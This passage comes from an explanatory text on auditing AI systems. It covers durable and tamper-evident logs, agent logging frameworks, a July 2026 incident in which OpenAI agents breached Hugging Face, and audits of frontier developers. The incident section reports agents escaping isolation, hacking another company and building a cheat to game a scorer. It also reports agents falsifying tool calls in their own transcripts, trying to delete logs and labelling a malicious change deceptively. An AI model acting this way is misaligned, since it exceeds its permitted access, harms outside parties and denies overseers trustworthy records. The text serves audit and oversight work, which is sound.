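Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that sealing a log can't reveal whether an entry was left out. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, every change to the chatbot had an approval. In the second, there was one more change, without approval, and the bank left it out of its log. The log, its signatures and every outside copy of its hashes are identical in both. An auditor who has only the log can't tell which history is real, and so can't properly conclude that every change had an approval.

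The proof leaves only one remedy, a record that someone else writes. In one of Zhao's invented cases, a signed log with a valid chain lists three emails from an AI system, while the company's mail gateway shows four. The extra email doesn't prove misconduct, because a person might have used the same account, but the auditor now knows where to look. At the bank, the auditor could compare the trail with the hosting company's record of who logged in to the server, or compare the number of conversations with a count from the bank's web gateway. The second record needs to cover the same events, and the people who run the chatbot must not be able to edit it.

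Refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting one. A single unapproved change disproves the claim that every change was approved, even if the log is missing other entries. But the auditor needs a complete record of approvals to be sure that a change was unapproved. The bank's trail has no approval for the two changes in May, which could mean that the committee never approved them or that nobody recorded its decision. The auditor should ask for the committee's minutes before calling this a breach.

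### When a record becomes durable

A log can also lose entries without anyone tampering with it. Computers usually hold new data in memory for a moment before writing them to disk. Suppose the bank adds a filter that decides whether each question may go to the chatbot and logs each decision. If the filter applies a decision while the record is only in memory, a crash can erase the record after the decision has taken effect.

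Shaw produced this failure by setting a database to confirm each record before it was on disk, then killing the database while requests were coming in. Over five runs, seven decisions that users had already received were missing from the log, at least one in every run. The hash chain still verified each time because the lost entries were the newest, which left a shorter but valid chain. When the database was set to confirm records only after they were on disk, the same crash lost nothing in five runs.

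Shaw then tried 13 kinds of failure on the safe version, including crashes, network faults and a full disk. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, no decision that a user had received was missing. Shaw built both the system and the checking program, ran everything on one laptop, and did not test a power cut. But the checking program caught the seven losses, so the fact that it found none in the safe version is some evidence that there were none.

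Beshane measured how much time waiting for the disk adds. The prototype checks each request against a policy, records the decision and answers. The receipt shows whether the record was already on disk. These are the median results with four parallel workers and 2,048-byte prompts.

| What the system does before it answers | Typical delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy, keeps no record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
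| Adds a signed record, without waiting for the disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Waits until the record's data are on disk | 16.02 ms | 240 |
| Waits for the data and the file's other details | 16.01 ms | 244 |

Each answer took about 113 times longer when the system waited for the disk than when it kept the record in memory. Much of the 16-millisecond delay was queueing, because the system writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The delay was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and about 32 with eight, while the number of requests per second hardly changed.

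This delay is acceptable for many uses. At 240 requests per second, the prototype could log more than 20 million decisions a day, probably far more than a bank's mortgage chatbot would need. A customer wouldn't notice an extra 16 milliseconds in a reply that takes seconds to write. Waiting makes even more sense for approvals and waivers, because a bank may record only a few of them a week, and losing one could leave a launch without any evidence that someone authorised it.

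The measurements come from one computer and one simple policy, with no network involved. Beshane discloses that an earlier paper on the system reported performance that the released prototype did not reproduce, so Beshane rebuilt it and set the test plan in advance.

How much durability slows logging also depends on the rest of the system. In Shaw's database, each record took about 13 milliseconds, only 2.5 of them spent waiting for the disk. Switching to the unsafe setting raised the limit for a single log from about 77 records per second to 96, a factor of about 1.25, compared with Beshane's factor of 113. An organisation that gives up durability for speed should be able to show its auditor how much speed it gained.

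The auditor also needs to know which database setting was in force throughout the audit period. In Shaw's test, one line of configuration decided whether a crash could erase evidence. An administrator could change that line temporarily and change it back without leaving any trace in the hash chain. To find out, the auditor must check who could alter the database's configuration and what records exist of past changes, both of which fall under ordinary IT general controls.

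## Logs of AI agents and the July 2026 OpenAI incident

The bank's chatbot could affect a customer only through what it wrote, so a record of questions and replies covered most of what it did. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as databases, email accounts and other programs. It may take hundreds of actions before giving a one-word reply, so a record of questions and replies could leave out most of what it did.

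*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company agent that looks up customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The recipient later complains that the email contained confidential information. In one version, a policy check had blocked the agent's first draft, and a person had then approved a reworded one. If the log contains only the request and the final email, the auditor can't tell that there was a first draft, let alone whether the rewording removed the confidential information or merely got it past the check.

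| What the log should record | In the email example | What it lets an auditor determine |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Who gave the task, and who approved which draft | Whether the approval covered the email that went out |
| Instructions | The request, standing instructions, and text from documents or other agents | Whether the agent disobeyed or followed a bad instruction |
| Tool calls and parameters | The search terms, the recipient and the text of each draft | Whether the agent looked up more customers than it needed |
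| Results | The records returned, and the messages "blocked" and "sent" | What the agent had in front of it when it wrote |
| Policy in force | The version of the data rules and the verdict on each draft | Whether the agent evaded the rule or the rule was too lax |
| Links between agents | The agent that asked for the email, with a reference to its log | Where the chain of requests began |

Each entry also needs a time and the versions of the model and its tools.

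No single organisation sees all of this. The model's developer knows which version ran, the deployer knows which employee gave the task and which policy applied, and the email provider has a record of which emails were sent. Each should log the events it can observe. Joining these records requires a shared number in each, as with the hiring tool's records, and the deployer has to arrange this by contract.

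### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security exercises. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software repository. Hundreds of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

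Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They answered seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI and did not give an audit opinion. However, the exercise instructions set one clear norm, which limited the agents to using the specified flaw.

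The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board by 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The message count comes from a copy of the board. The figure of 700 is less certain because it depends on an AI model's classification of what each agent was doing.

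### Checking that the records were complete

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. Each transcript is a step-by-step record of an agent's reasoning, actions and results. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators also received a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

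To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. Its own larger test put the share it could trace at roughly 30 percent, so the investigators had been working with less than a third of the relevant activity.

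OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a probable author. With only one message left unattributed, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that agents missing from the transcripts wrote fewer than about 5 percent of the messages. The larger set also changed the findings, because the investigators learned only at this stage that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

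The check works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same messages. It can't reveal agents that joined in without using the board. The investigators also found agents exchanging files elsewhere, though their searches suggested this was a small share of the traffic.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no timestamp for each action, which would have taken only a few bytes per step to record. OpenAI said it could not feasibly restore the timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from points where a transcript happened to show the time. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of about 139,000 estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so this test mostly covered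 the places where the method works best.

### Transcripts that recorded the wrong command

The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained the flag by a forbidden method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents still put great effort into faking the evidence.

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (7 percent) contain falsified tool calls. The agents had tampered with the software that carried out their commands, so the transcript listed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the listed command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" and came back immediately.

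All the cases the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot, and the agents' preparations were still visible in the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler falsification. Their count is a minimum because the AI classifier missed some falsified calls, including those of the agent that had started the main board.

As in the *Hearsay* experiment, a hash chain would not have exposed these entries, but a record outside the agents' control, such as a network log of the addresses they contacted, might have.

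Many agents also tried to delete evidence. They edited the log files they could access, but a separate mechanism recorded the transcripts, and the investigators saw no attempt succeed. The copy of the message board is slightly less reliable as evidence, because OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out.

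### The agents' reasoning as evidence of motive

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and the transcripts included this text. It is most useful for determining why the agents acted as they did. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported soon after the incident that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the exercises, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

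An AI model classified the reasons, often more than one per agent, why 100 agents joined the attack in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When asked for each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

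The agents' actions support the conclusion better than these percentages do. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours agents developed a universal cheat that let them compute the flag for any exercise. They had this cheat about two days before the attack. Although they could already get the flags, they still needed a way to make them look honestly earned, which required knowing how the scorer worked.

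Without the agents' written reasoning, it would have been very hard to explain why they attacked another company when they already had the right answer. They were acting on a false belief about the scorer, which an auditor could not have learned from a list of commands.

An agent's reasoning is evidence of what it treated as true, which may not be what happened. The agent that started the main board later wrote that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, apparently overlooking its own part in showing them how. The reasoning can also be selective. These agents did not seem to expect the scorer to read their reasoning, and a search found none that planned to manipulate it, which makes it more credible here. But a model that had learned that auditors read its reasoning might write it for them.

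An agent's descriptions of its actions to other people deserve less trust. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as "isolated diagnostics". An auditor who saw only the description would have mistaken the change for routine maintenance, but the content of the change revealed its purpose. An explanation that an agent gives when asked later has the same weakness, and it may not match what caused the action. The investigators couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

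Another organisation's records can settle some questions about the incident. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents finding that their credentials no longer worked. Hugging Face's access logs could also help test the agents' motive, because an agent looking for the scorer should have opened different files from one looking for customers' data.

### Limits of the investigation

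The transcripts were so long, often millions of words or word fragments each, that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. One of its analyses left out a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its review of the malicious change did not make clear that the change's description was deceptive. A follow-up review suggested that the first had overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change.

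The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Repeating part of the analysis with a different developer's model would have been a useful check.

These problems most affect findings that something was rare. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. But an early search for deception had missed the falsified tool calls, so a low count may be partly due to cases the model missed.

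OpenAI also chose the inquiry's dates and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They were not paid but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some judgement calls in the drafting.

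Greenblatt says the report does not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI had said that agents used such message boards from May and that the compromise of its systems continued after 13 July. The report is therefore good evidence of how these agents behaved in one week, but it can't support a conclusion about OpenAI's controls.

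### Five properties of an auditable agent

Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor needs five properties to reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. The table applies them to the OpenAI case.

| Property | Question for the auditor | In the OpenAI records |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Mostly recoverable, apart from falsified tool calls |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Some gaps, because system resets erased parts of transcripts and others ended early |
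| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the agent followed the rule? | Yes, for the rule on using only the specified flaw |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Good for links between agents; the investigation did not assess OpenAI's safeguards |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Partly dependent on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted |

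The third property allows for three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. Suppose a rule lets an agent look up only the customers its user is responsible for. If the log lists every database query but omits the search terms, an auditor can't determine whether the agent complied, and more entries of the same kind wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues prove that, for any rule a machine can check, no verdict is possible if a required field is missing from every relevant entry.

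They also measure coverage, the share of actions that appear in a log, separately from fidelity, the share of the information needed to reconstruct each action that the log records. A log with 190 of an agent's 200 queries has 95 percent coverage. If each entry contains only three of the five fields needed to reconstruct the query, the log's fidelity is 60 percent.

They rate integrity on a four-level scale, from no protection to signed records, which they say outsiders can verify without relying on the original system. This gives signatures too much credit, since an operator who holds the keys can still alter entries and re-sign them.

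The experiments in "Auditable Agents" come from separate studies and test parts of the framework. A scan of six open-source agent projects reported 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these findings do not directly measure auditability.

Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs, is closer to what an auditor needs. It allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and adds a signed record to a hash chain. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is a poor reason not to keep such records. The result on the 48 prepared attacks is less informative, because OpenAI's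 agents spent days searching for ways around the controls they encountered.

Another experiment dealt with missing logs. The researchers hid statistical patterns in the text that agents wrote, so that someone with the key could tell which agent had written each passage. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text correctly. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level accuracy was only 22 to 24 percent, though the alternative methods reached at most about 4 percent. Such a result could give an investigator a lead, but it wouldn't prove which agent ran a command, because the method identifies only which agent wrote the text.

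### What a flight recorder adds

*Agent Flight Recorder* implements similar requirements in a working program. Each event has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command as sent, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the software versions, and the agent that delegated the task. An auditor can compare the proposed action with the command to find cases where the approval was for something other than what was sent. This comparison would probably not have exposed the falsified calls at OpenAI, where agents interfered after the system had sent the command.

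The design leaves out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and suppliers' contracts may forbid logging it. The OpenAI case shows how much an investigation can lose without that reasoning. A company could instead keep it in a separate store, restrict access to it more tightly, and delete it sooner.

*Agent Flight Recorder* recommends that each approval carry a signature tied to the specific action. An auditor must also check whether the signer had authority to approve the action. After a case of mistaken identity on the message board, OpenAI's agents began signing their messages, and 19 of them signed 429 messages by the end of 13 July. A valid signature showed that a message came from the same agent as before, but not that anyone at OpenAI had authorised the action. In another case, an agent proposed a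 risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. A log that recorded this step as "approved" would be misleading.

The researchers tested the recorder mainly on artificial events. It took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for a plain log. They then edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone missed edits and deletions of the last event, while the version with Merkle trees detected every change. Only the version with outside anchoring detected a second, conflicting history.

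Structured fields also made the log easier to search. In a planted incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which only one was relevant, while a search by field returned only that match. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so results in real investigations are likely to be messier.

Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network, at the prices the researchers assumed. Like the hashes the bank emailed to its auditor, an anchor can't show that every action reached the recorder. It also doesn't prove that entries written after an intruder took over the computer are true. It can't restore lost content, because the blockchain holds only a hash for each batch. An operator could also delay an anchor while deciding what to put in the batch, so somebody has to check that anchors arrive on schedule.

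### Privacy and the cost of full recording

A full log of an agent's work contains whatever the agent read, including any customer files and passwords. The OpenAI agents posted private Hugging Face records on their message board, so preserving the board as evidence could also preserve stolen data.

*Agent Flight Recorder* reduces this exposure by encrypting the content of each event with its own key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and still confirm that the events belong to the anchored log. The protection depends on the operator's cooperation. If a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a batch of 100 events, the recipient can read all of them.

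Erasing one customer's data is awkward for the same reason. The operator can derive a deleted event key again from the batch key, so it has to destroy the batch key too. Before doing so, it must re-encrypt any of the other 99 events it wants to keep. It must also make sure that it can't recreate the batch key from its master secret.

Storage is a smaller burden. The recorder's test events took 512 bytes each, compared with 272 in a plain log. At 512 bytes per action, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would need about 190 gigabytes a year. Storing documents and reasoning would add much more, but even 1,300 transcripts of 20 megabytes each would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

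Reading the records costs far more than keeping them. The OpenAI investigation used $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, though this covered repeated analyses. At the same rate, a full review of 30,000 agents would cost about $9 million. Most auditors will have to rely on samples and searches by field, so well-structured records will be more useful to them than complete but unstructured ones.

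A deployer could use the same retention schedule as for a hiring tool, but delete document contents and reasoning sooner than approvals, policy decisions and tool calls. The schedule also needs to name someone who can stop all deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

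## Audits of AI developers against their own safety frameworks

The outside investigators of the July 2026 incident studied how OpenAI's agents behaved but did not examine whether OpenAI had followed its own safety rules. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models publish such rules in a safety framework. In it, a company describes the severe harms its models might cause, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and explains how it will test for them and respond to the results.

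A safety framework can serve as an audit criterion, as AstraZeneca's ethics principles did. It is often easier to audit than ethics principles because it can specify a test, a threshold and a required response, so nobody has to decide during the audit what "safe" means. For example, a hypothetical framework might include this rule: "Before each release, we give the model 100 hacking tasks. If it solves 50 or more, we do not release it until an outside team has tried and failed to get past its safeguards." An auditor can check which version the developer tested, how many tasks it solved, and whether the outside team's report predates the release.

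Even a rule this precise leaves room for choice. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of solving each task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 10 of the 100, far below the threshold. With 20 independent attempts per task, it will solve about 88, because the chance of failing all 20 is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12 percent. The developer could honestly report either score, because the invented rule doesn't specify the number of attempts. The auditor therefore has to find out whether the developer finalized its test method before seeing any results.

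### Checking one commitment

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed a less precise commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways during training or deployment.

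The table lists the evidence an auditor would need to verify this. The list is inferred from the commitment and the failures in the July incident.

| Evidence | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Computing bills and job schedules | Whether the company's list of model runs is complete |
| A dated list of the systems each type of run may contact | What "unintended" access means |
| Network settings and their change history | Whether the barriers were in place throughout the period |
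| Network logs that the models cannot alter | Which systems the models really contacted |
| Escape attempts that the auditor designs | Whether the barriers hold against a capable model |
| Alerts, shutdown times and complaints from other companies | Whether staff noticed unintended access and stopped it |

Suppose the computing bills show 4,000 runs in a quarter, but the company has network logs for only 3,920. The auditor should look into the 80 unlogged runs before sampling the rest, because they may also have been unrestricted.

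Read literally, the commitment would be broken by a single unintended intrusion. Before signing it, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments. But the commitment has no threshold or required response, so an auditor who found one minor escape in a million runs could report it but couldn't say whether the controls were good enough. Each company would have to set the threshold and response in its own framework.

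### Auditors by 31 December, standards by 31 January

The Accord describes four layers of safeguards: internal controls, an internal team that checks that the controls operate as intended, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

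The original text had no dates, but the White House published some after meeting the companies on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

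The companies are therefore hiring auditors a month before they have to finish the standards the auditors will need. That could be useful if the auditors can criticise the drafts, although they would then be applying standards they had helped to write. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. On 1 January an outsider may be able to confirm little more than that six companies have hired auditors.

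It is also unclear what the auditors will do. Under the Accord, they assess whether controls work. According to the White House statement, quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies will hire them "to monitor model safety". An evaluator could monitor model safety by testing finished models every few months, without examining the company's records.

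According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the Accord does not define who is qualified to carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

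By 6 December none of the deadlines had arrived, but Anthropic had started early. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access like an employee's and was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

### What three states require

State law is firmer than the Accord, though most of it concerns publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The reporting deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

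With these documents, an official can check whether a framework exists and whether an incident report arrived on time, but not whether the company ran the tests it promised or whether it overlooked any incidents. The law firm Akerman writes that neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 to require independent audits of large frontier developers. It is the only one of the three states with such a requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later.

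Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini limit it to the Act's section on safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general, together with an assessment of the developer's internal controls. The narrower reading is more likely because DLA Piper quotes the Act itself. If it is right, a developer that followed its framework but reported an incident three weeks late could get a clean audit report, because the audit would not cover the duty to report incidents.

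McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, explains that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and that the fee may not depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Skadden adds that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety, which few accounting firms had a few years ago.

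The rules give auditors stronger access rights than New York City gives auditors of hiring tools. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including, as Wilson Sonsini notes, unredacted versions of what it has published. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that developers must keep the unredacted information for five years. An auditor can therefore compare the public framework with the full one. The five-year requirement may not cover raw test logs, since a developer may never have published them in any form. If a developer deletes its 2027 logs after six months, the first auditor could have all of its policies but be unable to repeat its tests.

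The auditor's report must describe the developer's compliance or lack of it and include recommendations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine describes this as a whistleblower protection, but the summaries could also help an auditor. For example, if an employee complained that the team had dropped a failed test from the file, the auditor could learn of an omission that they couldn't detect from the file alone.

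### Four levels of assurance and the access they need

The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how deeply an auditor should look. The table lists the access that Brundage and colleagues consider typical at each level. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. Each level also includes the access listed for the levels above it in the table.

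| Level and duration | Access | What the auditor can detect | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Outputs of several model versions, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate: months | Part of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Careless practice and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
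| AAL-3, high: several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; the right to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; hardware checks; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

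For the invented rule on hacking tasks, an AAL-1 auditor could run the 100 tasks and report the score. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat the company's own test, read the record of the release decision and ask the people who made it whether anyone had pressured them. An Illinois audit assesses whether the developer complied with its framework, so it seems to need at least AAL-2, and the "reasonably necessary" materials ought to be enough for that. A developer could still dispute how much of the model's internals an auditor reasonably needs.

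Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 was already feasible when they wrote, and they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment, and estimated that either would cost several million dollars a year.

Under their framework, an auditor should also draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may. Auditors should state the assumptions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion should lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a finding that a company's safeguards blocked attacks in March would lapse if engineers replaced the safeguards in April, even if the next annual audit was months away.

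Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI developers and would gain from wider use of audits. This is a reason for caution about how much auditing the paper recommends. It matters less for the table, which states unusually plainly what each level misses.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. METR completed the review in November 2026, with much deeper access than most outsiders get. The review measures acceleration and does not audit compliance, but a safety framework may depend on such a measurement, for instance if it requires stronger security once AI has doubled the pace of research.

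METR's researchers studied non-public evidence at Anthropic and published their conclusions about risk. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

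Anthropic's reason for withholding the information was that it could help other AI developers move faster. That is plausible, since a competitor would want to know how another company speeds up its research. But the evidence most useful to a competitor could also be the most worrying to the public, and a reader can't tell whether Anthropic made the right choice about what to withhold.

The redactions matter more because METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. If the evidence were clear-cut, such as a log of a forbidden launch, readers would only have to trust that METR had seen it, but here they also have to trust METR's judgement. A second evaluator with the same access would help, because any disagreement between the two would show how much the conclusion depended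 on the evaluator.

The disclosure terms still improve on an ordinary redacted report, which may not tell readers whether the redactions cover a footnote or the main finding. But Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The METR review can't settle that, because it covers one question at one company that had volunteered.

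### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company may also offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence of good governance. This international standard, published in 2023, covers AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage AI. An outside certifier checks, among other things, that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed its AI risks and their effects on people, audited itself and corrected the faults it found. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year.

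The certificate means that this system met the standard in the areas the certifier sampled. It applies only to the scope written on it, which may be one product or division. The organisation also decides which of the standard's listed controls it needs, and must justify leaving any out. A buyer should therefore ask for the scope and the list of controls as well as the certificate.

The standard doesn't limit a model's capabilities, and the certifier doesn't have to test any models. A developer could hold a valid certificate while its newest model solved 90 of 100 hacking tasks, provided the company had assessed the risk and the right managers had accepted it. The certificate is useful evidence that somebody was responsible for accepting the risk, but it is almost no evidence of whether accepting it was a good decision.

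Some newer schemes add technical tests. Desai describes one, offered jointly by the accountants' body AICPA and a company called AIUC, that combines an examination of a firm's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents. This would fill part of the gap for a business that sells agents, but it does not replace examining how a frontier developer trains its models.

### Audit-washing

Critics worry that these audits will become audit-washing, in which a company uses a favourable audit to look safe without being seriously tested. The risk is greatest when the company writes its own norms. Suppose developer A promises to "take appropriate measures" against misuse by hackers, while developer B adopts the rule about 100 tasks. B's model solves 52, and B releases it two days before the outside team reports. An auditor must record a breach by B, but will struggle to show that A's measures were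 not "appropriate", even if A ran no tests.

An audit duty could make frameworks worse, because a developer facing its first Illinois audit in 2028 has a motive to replace its thresholds with softer wording in 2027. Akerman describes the Illinois law as a transparency requirement that leaves the public and others to make their own judgements, but the public may not notice the change. An auditor can detect it by comparing successive versions of the framework and checking whether the company relaxed a rule shortly after a model failed it.

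Supporters of audits have three main replies. The most direct is to set minimum standards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies, and to choose their own measures where necessary. Developer A could then fail for having no tests. The standards due under the Accord in January could serve this purpose, but each company will adopt these internal standards for itself, so the original problem may recur.

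Independent auditors are another safeguard. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks each developer to admit several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree.

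Existing arrangements don't clearly meet these conditions. METR chose its own conclusions, but Anthropic's right to redact METR's review is hard to reconcile with full editorial control. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, and the share of that work involving Anthropic's models is relevant to judging its independence. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund evaluators.

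Brundage and colleagues would go further, with waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to inspect the auditors. At AAL-3 and above, they would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. Of the proposals on independence, this funding rule most directly addresses the auditor's wish to be rehired, but no one has yet agreed to provide the money.

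Published findings let outsiders judge how demanding an audit was. The letter calls for evaluators to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and Illinois will require a redacted report. A useful report on developer A would state that the developer's framework names no test for hacking ability, so that readers don't mistake compliance for evidence that the model is safe. Somebody must also act on the findings, as New York City's weakly enforced hiring law shows. The first Illinois reports that could prompt such action are more than a year away.
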